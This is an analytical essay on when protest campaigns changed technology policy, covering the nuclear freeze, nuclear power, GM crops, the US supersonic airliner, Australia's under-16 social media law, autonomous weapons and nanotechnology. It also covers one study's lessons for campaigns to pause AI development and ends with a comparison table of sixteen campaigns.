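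These studies are a limited guide for campaigners. Most Americans already favoured a freeze, which left few people to convert, and the film recommended no policy. The studies also lacked a clean comparison group, because weeks of news coverage reached people who never watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in viewers and non-viewers. A film about a danger that people had not yet formed opinions about might change more minds. Still, it is sobering that such a vivid film, seen by so many people, had no measurable effect on policy preferences.

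The most important viewer of *The Day After* was President Reagan, who wrote in his memoirs that it "left me greatly depressed". David Craig, a television producer and scholar interviewed in WGBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023), argues that the film barely moved the public but changed the president. Overpeck finds no immediate change in what Reagan did. Reagan sped up research on missile defence and went ahead with deploying new missiles in Europe.

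### Did the freeze movement change Reagan's policy?

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, thinks the nuclear freeze campaign influenced US policy. His best evidence is that Reagan's officials feared it. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran a group drawn from several departments that sent officials round the country to speak against it. Reagan himself claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence of this.

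Reagan also changed how he talked. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. The remark to Shultz is unusually direct evidence of the campaigns' influence, because Reagan gave the political pressure as his reason.

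The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more generally in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest can push a president into arms talks by threatening his electoral support, strengthening his critics in Congress, or giving arguments to officials who already want to negotiate. A movement can therefore influence policy without winning its own demand.

Sceptics offer two other explanations. Many conservatives credit Reagan's military build-up. *How We Ended the Cold War*, in The Nation, summarises their argument that the build-up frightened Soviet leaders and threatened to bankrupt them. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 and badly needed to spend less on weapons. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons for years, so his apparent conversion may have come partly from his own views.

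The movement's pressure also had results that its members hated. According to Peterson, the White House decided to attack the movement directly after Republican losses in the 1982 midterm elections. This culminated in March 1983, when Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. The promise of a defense against nuclear weapons gave frightened voters an alternative to a freeze.

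Wittner goes too far when he writes that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. Both sides had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals by then, but the Soviet Union was also collapsing. He also argues that Western peace groups influenced Gorbachev, who met their leaders and said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Gorbachev was courting Western opinion when he said it, so the remark deserves somewhat less weight. At a Wilson Center event, a historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly agreed with Wittner's thesis but disagreed on important points.

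The clearest example of protesters shaping the terms of a nuclear treaty comes from Europe. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American medium-range missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had taken this "zero option" from protesters' banners, according to the History News Network. The administration meant the offer to undermine the protesters. But a change of leader in Moscow made the terms acceptable, and in 1987 Gorbachev agreed to remove the missiles and the two countries signed a treaty that abolished the whole class.

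### Did the rally make the superpowers step back?

Irreplaceable claims that the rally made Washington and Moscow step back, but its only evidence is the order of events, and even that order does not fit the claim well.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the zero option |
| April 1982 | Reagan begins saying that a nuclear war must never be fought |
| June 1982 | The Central Park rally |
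| March 1983 | Reagan gives the "evil empire" speech and announces missile defence |
| April 1983 | American fighters deliberately enter Soviet airspace during an exercise |
| September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board |
| November 1983 | The Soviet military nearly mistakes a NATO exercise for a first strike, and new American missiles arrive in Europe |
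| December 1983 | The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moves its Doomsday Clock from four minutes to midnight to three |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power |
| December 1987 | The superpowers sign the treaty on medium-range missiles |

The concessions that Wittner and others trace most directly to protest came before the rally, when the movement was still growing. In the eighteen months after the rally, the superpowers moved closer to nuclear war. Protest peaked that day and then "receded steadily", according to The Nation's *Remembering June 12*. The movement may still have had delayed effects, since Reagan's remark to Shultz suggests that it was on his mind more than a year later. But the rally cannot be credited with the superpowers' retreat, which began about three years later under a new Soviet leader. The superpowers never negotiated the freeze that the marchers were asking for.

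## Why did some countries restrict nuclear power and genetically modified crops while others did not?

Nuclear power allows a more controlled comparison than the freeze campaign, because we can't observe the 1980s without that campaign. In the 1970s most rich democracies planned to build reactors and faced the same oil crisis, and most had a movement that tried to stop the reactors. By the mid-1980s France had built most of its planned reactors and Denmark had built none. Genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists alter in the laboratory, reached shops at about the same time in the 1990s in Europe and the United States, but they also fared very differently there.

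### Four countries and one technology

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). Similar kinds of people opposed nuclear power in all four countries, and similar alliances of companies and officials promoted it. He therefore used differences in their political systems to explain why protesters behaved differently and got different results.

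Kitschelt divided political opportunity into how open a political system is to new demands and how well the state can carry out the policies it chooses. A system is more open if it has many parties and factions, a legislature that can act independently of the government, easy access to ministries for interest groups, and some routine way of working new demands into compromises. A state can carry out its policies more effectively if power is centralised, the government has strong control over finance and industry, and courts rarely obstruct it.

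The delays in this table are averages for reactors that were due for completion between 1976 and 1980, as they stood in 1984.

| Country | Open to new demands? | Strong capacity? | Main tactics | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Party politics and a referendum | 26 months |
| United States | Yes | No | Hearings, lawsuits and ballot measures | 86 months |
| France | No | Yes | Demonstrations and site occupations | 16 months |
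| West Germany | No | No | Lawsuits and site occupations | 56 months |

The openness of each country's political system mostly explains the tactics that opponents of nuclear power used. They worked through official channels where they could get a hearing and protested at construction sites where they could not. There were exceptions, such as the 1977 occupation of the Seabrook site in New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 people. Kitschelt adds that the student movements of the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden and the United States, so the difference probably wasn't specific to nuclear power.

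The state's capacity to carry out its plans better explains the delays, which were long in the United States and West Germany, where that capacity was weak. But delays did not necessarily end a programme. When Kitschelt wrote, no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

He also distinguished between gains in procedure (new ways to take part), gains in policy, and changes to the political system itself. Swedish campaigners got a referendum in 1980, in which all three options on the ballot promised to end nuclear power eventually. French campaigners got very little. From 1981 a Socialist government allowed local votes on reactors, but regional bodies could overrule them. In West Germany, the established parties' reluctance to take up the issue helped produce a new party, the Greens.

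Later events have weakened some of Kitschelt's account. Sweden's parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, then dropped the deadline, and six of the country's twelve reactors still run. The comparison is also weak. Kitschelt classified four countries on two yes-or-no measures, and each country had a different combination of answers, so he had no second country with the same combination on which to test his predictions.

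### Adding fourteen more countries

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb studied 18 countries up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. He measured the success of each country's anti-nuclear movement by the share of planned reactors that never ran or had to close. A country that planned ten reactors and ended up with six would score 40%. This is fairer than comparing how much nuclear electricity countries produce. Canada got only 12% of its electricity from reactors and Switzerland 37%, but by Kolb's measure the Swiss movement achieved far more, because Switzerland had planned to build more reactors than it did.

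Across the whole sample, the success of anti-nuclear movements was linked to public hostility to nuclear power and, more closely, to disagreement about it among politicians. Stronger movements were not significantly more successful. France had one of the strongest, and it failed almost completely, while moderate movements in Norway, Ireland and Denmark kept reactors out altogether.

Political openness, as Kitschelt defined it, had no significant effect across the 18 countries. The effect became significant once Kolb excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, whose governments had not yet introduced nuclear power when the protests began. Kolb's explanation is that these governments could drop the idea at little cost. Governments that had already spent heavily were unwilling to change course, so campaigners had to obstruct the work, and they needed courts, state governments or other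 institutions with the power to delay it.

Kitschelt and Kolb also define openness differently. Kitschelt classed West Germany as closed and Sweden as open, while Kolb put West Germany among the most open countries and Sweden among the fairly closed ones. Kolb's index gives points for federalism and for courts that can overrule the government, both of which West Germany had. Kitschelt counted those features as limits on the state's capacity. They still largely agree that campaigners did better against an existing programme in countries where more institutions could block it.

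French campaigners sued over more than fourteen planned nuclear plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost almost every time, because French law let judges examine little beyond whether officials had followed the licensing procedure. German law also let judges rule on safety, but they rejected every suit while the main parties agreed on nuclear power. Their rulings became inconsistent only when that agreement began to break down after 1975. In 1977 German courts suspended construction at four sites. In the case of one site, Brokdorf, the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians had not settled it.

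Kolb's measure counts every planned reactor that a country failed to build, including those that utilities dropped because they no longer needed the electricity. His correlations therefore can't show on their own that protest kept reactors from being built.

His case histories are more convincing on that point, especially Denmark's. In August 1976 Prime Minister Anker Jørgensen learned from polls how strongly the public opposed nuclear power. He declared that Denmark would introduce it only with broad public support, and the government stopped the nuclear part of its energy plan. Ireland's case is less clear. Its government postponed a planned reactor in 1980 after large protests and after the main opposition party had backed away from nuclear power, but slow growth in electricity demand had already stalled the project once.

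Luck also played a part. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf and then held a referendum in 1978 on whether to switch it on. The government expected to win, but 50.47% voted against, and the reactor never started. Leading conservatives had urged a No vote, although their party took no official side. Kolb thinks that without their opposition, voters would almost certainly have approved the reactor.

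### Protest or cost?

The United States is the hardest case to judge, because so many reactors failed there for so many possible reasons. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), American utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, or 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. They had spent about $10 billion on them. Utilities often gave more than one reason for a cancellation:

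| Reason | Reactors |
| --- | --- |
| Lower forecasts of demand for electricity | About 50 |
| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

Protest is not among the listed causes. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, had reached much the same conclusion, although its five causes included doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power. Campaigners would have had the most direct effect on state refusals, but political opposition was only one of several grounds for those.

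Lower demand can't be the whole explanation, though, because utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units over the same years, with about a fifth of the capacity. To explain why nuclear plants were easier to give up, the Energy Information Administration points to their higher cost, longer construction times and uncertain final cost, all of which campaigners could make worse.

Delay is expensive because a half-built reactor earns nothing while interest on its loans accumulates. A utility that has borrowed $1 billion at 10% and finishes five years late owes about $1.6 billion before it sells any electricity. Kolb cites a German estimate that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without the delays from court orders and changing safety rules. If that estimate is roughly right, the cost and protest explanations partly overlap, because protest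 helped cause the delays that raised costs.

But campaigners did not cause all of the delay. Early reactors had revealed safety problems that nobody foresaw, and regulators would have had to deal with many of them anyway. The German estimate doesn't separate the delay caused by campaigners from the delay caused by these problems.

France's state-owned utility also faced slower growth in demand, but it kept building because the state wanted the reactors. In the United States, private utilities needed state commissions to approve their prices, and a commission that wanted a reactor could have kept the project going by quickly approving higher bills. So even the shortage of money was partly political. Nobody can measure exactly how much each cause contributed, but weak demand and high interest rates probably caused more American reactor cancellations than protest did. Protest helps to explain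 why utilities gave up reactors more readily than coal plants.

### What the accidents changed

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and required evacuation plans before any new plant could open. The accident also brought many more people into the anti-nuclear movement. The industry was already declining, since utilities had cancelled 28 of the 100 reactors before 1977, but the accident helped to finish it. By 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described nuclear power as something "that no electric utility would seriously consider".

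After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, voters in different countries had different ways to respond. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactor by 1990. France continued with nuclear power. West Germany's Social Democrats, who had governed while reactors were being built in the 1970s, committed themselves to closing the plants, but they were in opposition.

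Germany began to phase out nuclear power only after the Social Democrats and Greens won the 1998 election and formed a new government. They agreed with the utilities in 2000 to limit the reactors' lifetimes and made the agreement law in 2002. Angela Merkel's conservative-led coalition extended those lifetimes in late 2010. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors offline within days. Her party then lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to the Greens. In June, parliament voted overwhelmingly to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

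Germany's government kept its last three reactors running a little longer when Russia cut off its gas, then closed them in April 2023. In a poll that month, about six in ten Germans called the phase-out a mistake. Policy inertia usually frustrates people who want change, but here it protected a change that campaigners had already won.

Although the French public saw the same pictures from Fukushima as people elsewhere, opposition to nuclear power fell in France in 2011 and 2012, according to *A Campaign Effect* (Brouard, Gougou and colleagues, 2013). The title refers to the presidential election campaign, in which nuclear power divided the parties. The Socialists had made a pact with the Greens to reduce France's dependence on reactors, which gave voters on the right a partisan reason to defend them. *Policy beyond politics?*, a study of French nuclear policy, likewise gives more weight to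 party and coalition strategy than earlier explanations did. France passed a law in 2015 to cut the nuclear share of its electricity to half, closed one plant, and then abandoned the target.

Merkel's extension of reactor lifetimes would probably have stood for some years if the Fukushima accident had not happened. But the accident would probably have had no more effect in Germany than it did in France without the anti-nuclear movement and the party that came out of it. Germany's phase-out also depended on voting rules that let a small party into government.

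### How GM food lost Europe's supermarkets

European governments and the public paid little attention to GM crops before the mid-1990s, although activists had been raising the issue since the 1980s. *Go Mobilize?* (Charlie Harrison, 2023), a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that opposition then rose quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, it went from 46% to 65% in France, 33% to 51% in Britain and 51% to 81% in Greece.

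GM soya arrived from America in 1996, during a scandal over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. After insisting for years that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that March that BSE had probably given people a fatal brain disease. BSE is unrelated to genetic modification, but the same kinds of officials were now vouching for GM food. News in February 1997 of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, added to the unease.

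The BSE scandal explains less than people often think. Almost all the sick cattle were British, and Greece did not find a case until 2001, yet opposition rose more in Greece than in Britain. Beef scares made the news all over Europe, but something besides local experience of BSE contributed. Harrison attributes much of the rise to newspapers, whose coverage became more hostile as well as more frequent.

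Campaigners targeted supermarkets, with Friends of the Earth handing out leaflets outside them. British supermarkets sold a great deal of food under their own names, so they stood to take the blame for it. The supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. Its rivals then risked looking careless, and the other big chains and several food manufacturers followed by the spring of 1999. They lost little by doing so, because GM ingredients offered shoppers almost nothing. People had bought GM food when it did offer them something. A cheaper, clearly labelled GM tomato paste had sold well in two British chains since 1996, but it too disappeared as the chains dropped GM ingredients.

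Other activists made research expensive by destroying crops, often in secret. Protecting one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the collapse of the market would have discouraged companies too.

In 1997 several countries banned crops that the European Union (EU) had already approved, and Green parties sat in some of those governments. In June 1999 five countries declared that they would block new approvals, and under EU rules five were enough to do so. The EU had approved a GM crop in 1998 and did not approve another until 2004, when it let in a type of sweetcorn. Harrison dates the halt to 1999–2002, counting from the five countries' declaration to the arrival of stricter rules.

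Farmers in Europe grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Campaigns against GM crops have had much less effect on Europe's imports. It buys millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed its animals, and shops don't have to label the meat as coming from GM-fed animals.

### Why American campaigners got so little

American groups made the same arguments, and some belonged to the same international networks. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro attribute the movement's successes partly to its members' shared worldview, which sustained their sense of urgency, and partly to openings created by the way the industry was organised. Those openings were much smaller in the United States.

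The US Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 to treat most GM foods like any others, with no special approval or label. No scandal like BSE had discredited the agency, and no Green party was in government. Farmers adopted the seeds so quickly that by 1999 about half of American soya was GM, and processors mixed it with non-GM soya. An American supermarket that wanted to avoid GM soya would have had to rebuild its supply chain, while a British one in 1998 could still buy non-GM soya fairly easily.

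The United States had its own focusing event in 2000, when campaigners paid for tests that found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products and the maker withdrew the seed, but the rules for other GM crops changed little.

American campaigners did better where a buyer had a brand or an export market to protect. Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, stopped selling GM potatoes in 2001, after McDonald's told suppliers it did not want them. It shelved GM wheat in 2004, when American farmers feared that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. American regulators had approved the potatoes and were reviewing the wheat. GM soya faced the same regulators and public but stayed on the market, which is good evidence that the buyers were decisive.

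Harrison cites research that found no overall difference in how precautionary Europe and the United States are, so a general difference in caution probably does not explain the contrast. The United States, for example, banned CFC aerosols while European producers were still making them. Harrison also cites a study of lobbying in which companies and citizens' groups in Europe each got their way about 60% of the time, while in the United States companies succeeded 89% of the time and citizens' groups 40%. That would help to explain why similar campaigns had different results, although a group's success rate also depends on how ambitious its demands are.

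### The harm that critics blame on these campaigns

When a reactor closes or never opens, something else has to generate the electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated how power plants would have run if Germany had kept open the reactors it closed after Fukushima. Coal replaced much of the lost output, and they estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. No accident at a German reactor had ever killed close to that many members of the public.

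Campaigners reply that Germany replaced its reactors with wind and solar power. Renewable sources supplied about 17% of its electricity in 2010 and more than half in 2023, and coal generation roughly halved over that time. The coalition that set the first closure dates also passed the subsidies that made the growth in renewables possible. Campaigners can therefore answer the charge that the phase-out increased coal burning over the long run, but not the economists' objection, because the new wind and solar farms could have displaced more coal, sooner, if the reactors had stayed open. Campaigners can also point to the waste, which has no permanent store, and to the small chance of an accident far worse than any Germany has had.

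Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the United States could have avoided 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2.3 million early deaths by building reactors in place of fossil fuel plants after the Three Mile Island accident. They blame the accident for the lost reactors. Their figures probably far overstate the harm done by either the accident or the protests, because the estimates start from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. Utilities had ordered only about a quarter of that capacity, and were cancelling orders for lack of demand before the accident.

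Critics of Europe's restrictions on GM crops say they harmed people who had no say in European politics. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in poorer countries. African countries that sell food to Europe had reason to avoid these crops. In 2002 Zambia turned away American GM maize during a food shortage, partly to protect its exports. Campaigners against GM crops answered that donors could have sent other grain, or money to buy it. They also point out that farmers have to buy patented seed, and that a major pest in India has become resistant to the GM cotton designed to kill it.

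Scientists announced Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, in 2000 as a way to give vitamin A to poor children, who can go blind or die without enough of it. Greenpeace opposed it, and protesters wrecked a trial in the Philippines in 2013. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, but a court withdrew the approval in 2024 after a petition from Greenpeace and a farmers' group. Campaigners can't be responsible for the whole delay, because the rice wasn't ready for most of those years. In 2014, the institute developing it reported that it still yielded less than ordinary varieties. Greenpeace argues that supplements and better diets already work, which is true where they reach people.

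### What Harrison concluded about pausing AI

Harrison wanted to know whether protests could bring about a pause in AI development, led by the United States acting alone, within about five years. He chose GM crops because opponents stopped them in Europe without a disaster showing that the technology itself was harmful. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM history and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten hours on research into social movements, and he is less confident in his lessons for AI. He disclosed that he had joined AI protests.

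Some of his findings were encouraging for protesters. Small stunts got GM food wide coverage, and he found no protests in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. The European campaign beat a rich industry that spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign in 1998. Events such as BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep can change how people see a technology even though they have no logical bearing on its safety.

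He nevertheless concluded that a pause would be hard to win soon, mainly because he could find no party in power that wanted to pause AI, whereas GM protesters had allies in government. Politicians who believe AI is extremely powerful may want their own country to develop it first. He also doubted that boycotts would work, since AI has so many uses that people would struggle to avoid it, and its makers were already losing money. European countries could push one another toward stricter rules on GM food, but if an American state restricted AI training, the companies might just move to another state.

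Harrison advised campaigners to talk about injustice, such as a few executives deciding for everyone, because estimates of risk seldom move people to act. This fits the finding by van Zomeren and colleagues that anger predicts protest better than judgements of unfairness do. Harrison also suggested an alliance with artists, whose work AI companies had used for training, and advised against sabotaging chip supplies.

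Parts of the study are now out of date. Harrison thought AI companies were lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had, and warned that this could change quickly. AI companies now have large revenues to lose, which weakens one of his arguments against boycotts. The AI industry still has no equivalent of the supermarkets, which could refuse GM food on behalf of millions of shoppers at almost no cost to themselves.

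Harrison also chose a campaign that won, and a single success can't show which of its features mattered. The American GM campaign is a useful check because it had most of the features he recommends, including a villain in Monsanto and a broad set of allies. In a later forum discussion, Harrison, posting as charlieh943, acknowledged that the atomic scientists might be a closer match in one respect, because many AI researchers are themselves protesting, whereas Greenpeace and farmers led the campaign against GM crops.

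## Which conditions separate campaigns that changed policy from those that did not?

Four more cases help compare successful and failed campaigns. Campaigners in the United States stopped a supersonic airliner before it was built, and Australia went from a public campaign to a minimum age for social media within 2024. AI researchers have asked for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 without getting a treaty, and warnings about nanotechnology in the early 2000s mobilized almost nobody.

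### An airliner that lost its funding

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to helping build a supersonic transport, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were already developing Concorde. According to *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), the government spent nearly a billion dollars on the design over eight years.

A plane flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people hear as a boom along a strip of ground tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of the residents it polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. By 1969 the planned supersonic airliner had more than doubled in weight, and its expected boom at cruising speed was about 50% stronger than those in the test.

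William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 and ran it from home in the evenings. It grew to about 4,000 members. Newspapers reprinted his maps of the "bang zones" that regular supersonic flights would create.

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport (SST) project in 1969. Both were hostile, and one recommended ending it, but he went ahead and Congress approved the money by its usual wide margin. Half a year later the House approved it by only 176 votes to 172, and in December 1970 the Senate voted it down. Between the 1969 approval and the Senate vote, Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, testified that a fleet of SSTs might damage the upper atmosphere. The physicist Richard Garwin, whose name was on the report that recommended ending the project, told Congress that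 one SST would make as much noise at take-off as 50 jumbo jets. Environmental groups also made the plane an issue in the autumn 1970 elections.

The plane's chief defenders were the two senators from Washington state, where its maker, Boeing, was based. They controlled a great deal of federal spending and had relied on trading favours, but an aide to one of them said afterwards that this doesn't work once the whole country is watching. That is close to Culpepper's argument about quiet politics. Both houses ended the funding in March 1971, and the Senate voted 58 to 37 against reviving it that May, according to Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

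Historians and participants disagree about why the American supersonic airliner was cancelled. *The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's paper, credits the sonic boom. Primack and von Hippel think the boom drew the public's attention, but that Congress withdrew the money mainly because it had better uses for it and experts had testified that the plane would barely be profitable. Harrison, who studied the GM protests, suggests in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) that technical trouble and rising costs may have mattered more than protest. These explanations overlap, because many of the FAA's market forecasts had assumed supersonic flights over land, and in 1969 the government answered its critics by promising there would be none over the United States. Anger about the boom therefore probably helped make the plane a bad investment. It didn't stop Britain and France from building Concorde, though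 that plane sold so badly that only 14 flew for airlines.

### Australia's first year of age limits

Technologists had warned about social media and children well before Australia acted. In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that God only knew what it was doing to children's brains. The campaign for a law took off in 2024, after the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, in which he blames phones and social media for a rise in teenage mental illness. News Corp's Australian newspapers began a campaign in May, and the opposition promised a ban in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced his own plan in September, and Parliament passed the law in November, with an election due by the following May.

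The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and it does not punish children or parents. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026). But one child can have several accounts, so the survey figures are more useful. The regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. Its first results compare the weeks before the law took effect with a point about three months after.

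| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Had used social media without their parents knowing | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* (2026) reports that about half the children who kept accounts said the platform had never asked them to verify their age. A University of Newcastle study of 408 young people, published in The BMJ, found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms. An earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents was more favorable to the law. *Is Australian Social Media Age Gating Working?* (Howell, 2026) reports that the share who said their child had an account fell from just under half to 31.3%. But parents had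 also become less aware of what their children were doing, so the children's own answers are probably more reliable.

In March 2026 eSafety said it had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Some children had been able to repeat an age check until they passed. Parliament has since doubled the maximum fine to 109 million Australian dollars. HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year of Australia under-16* (2026) reports that half of Meta's removals came after July, which Meta attributes to better AI detection. Reddit is challenging the law in Australia's top court.

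The campaign won its law very quickly but has not got most under-16s off social media. Enforcement may improve, and a parent who campaigned for the law said he mainly wanted to change what families consider normal, a change that would take more than a year to show up.

### A treaty that one country can block

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Human rights groups began campaigning against such weapons in 2012. In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In August 2017, the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies warned the United Nations about these weapons. That November, campaigners released "Slaughterbots", a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students and politicians, and millions of people watched it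 online.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch and its allies asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference instead gave government experts two more years of talks. They are to recommend in 2028 whether any agreement should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

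Most governments already agree with the campaigners. A United Nations committee backed work towards negotiations by 156 votes to 5 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), and 163 states backed a call to negotiate in October 2026. But the convention decides by consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

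Campaigners against autonomous weapons could take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Opponents of landmines left the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where autonomous weapons are now discussed, and got their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that by the end of 2026, activists were saying that militaries in a few conflicts had already used drones that pick their own targets.

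### The nanotechnology alarm that didn't spread

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine that people should give up some research on it, along with some genetics and robotics. He feared machines that copy themselves. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had championed such machines, had already described a worst case in which they consume everything and leave "grey goo". Michael Crichton wrote a bestselling novel about a swarm of them in 2002, and the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on making nanomaterials.

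In December 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Surveys throughout the decade found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Overall federal funding for the field was rising in the early 2000s, although Harrison lists cuts to nanotechnology funding in that period as an example of restraint. The research that lacked money was on the kind of molecular manufacturing Drexler proposed, which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley publicly argued was impossible.

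That dispute may explain part of the silence, because a prominent chemist was saying the feared machines would never exist. The nanotechnology products in shops were ordinary goods such as sun cream and stain-resistant trousers. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany reported breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. This looked like the start of a scandal until tests found no nanoparticles in the spray. The EU later required cosmetics to list nanomaterials on their labels.

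### Sixteen campaigns compared

The table lists these four with the earlier cases. "Divided industry" means that some makers or sellers of the technology backed the restriction. "One decision" means that the technology depended on a body that could stop it by refusing money, a licence or approval. "Allies in office" are people who had a say in the decision and sided with the campaign. The last column counts the years from an early public warning to a law, treaty or official decision that restricted the technology.

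| Campaign | Harm people can picture | Clear demand | Substitute | Divided industry | Allies in office | Focusing event | One decision | One country could act alone | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian control of atomic energy, US | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 (1945–46) |
| Gene splicing, US | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2 (1974–76) |
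| CFC sprays, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 (1974–78) |
| Social media age limit, Australia | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 7 (2017–24) |
| Open-air nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 9 (1954–63) |
| GM crops, EU | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 or more (1980s–99) |
| Supersonic airliner, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 11 (1960–71) |
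| Nuclear power, Denmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 11 (1974–85) |
| CFCs worldwide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 13 (1974–87) |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | About 30 (to 2002) |
| **"Yes" among these ten** | 9 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 8 | |
| International control of the bomb | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
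| Nuclear freeze | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | None |
| Nuclear power, France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None that lasted |
| GM crops, US | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Labels only |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | None |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | Partly | – | No | No | No | No | No | Labels only (EU) |
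| **"Yes" among these six** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | |

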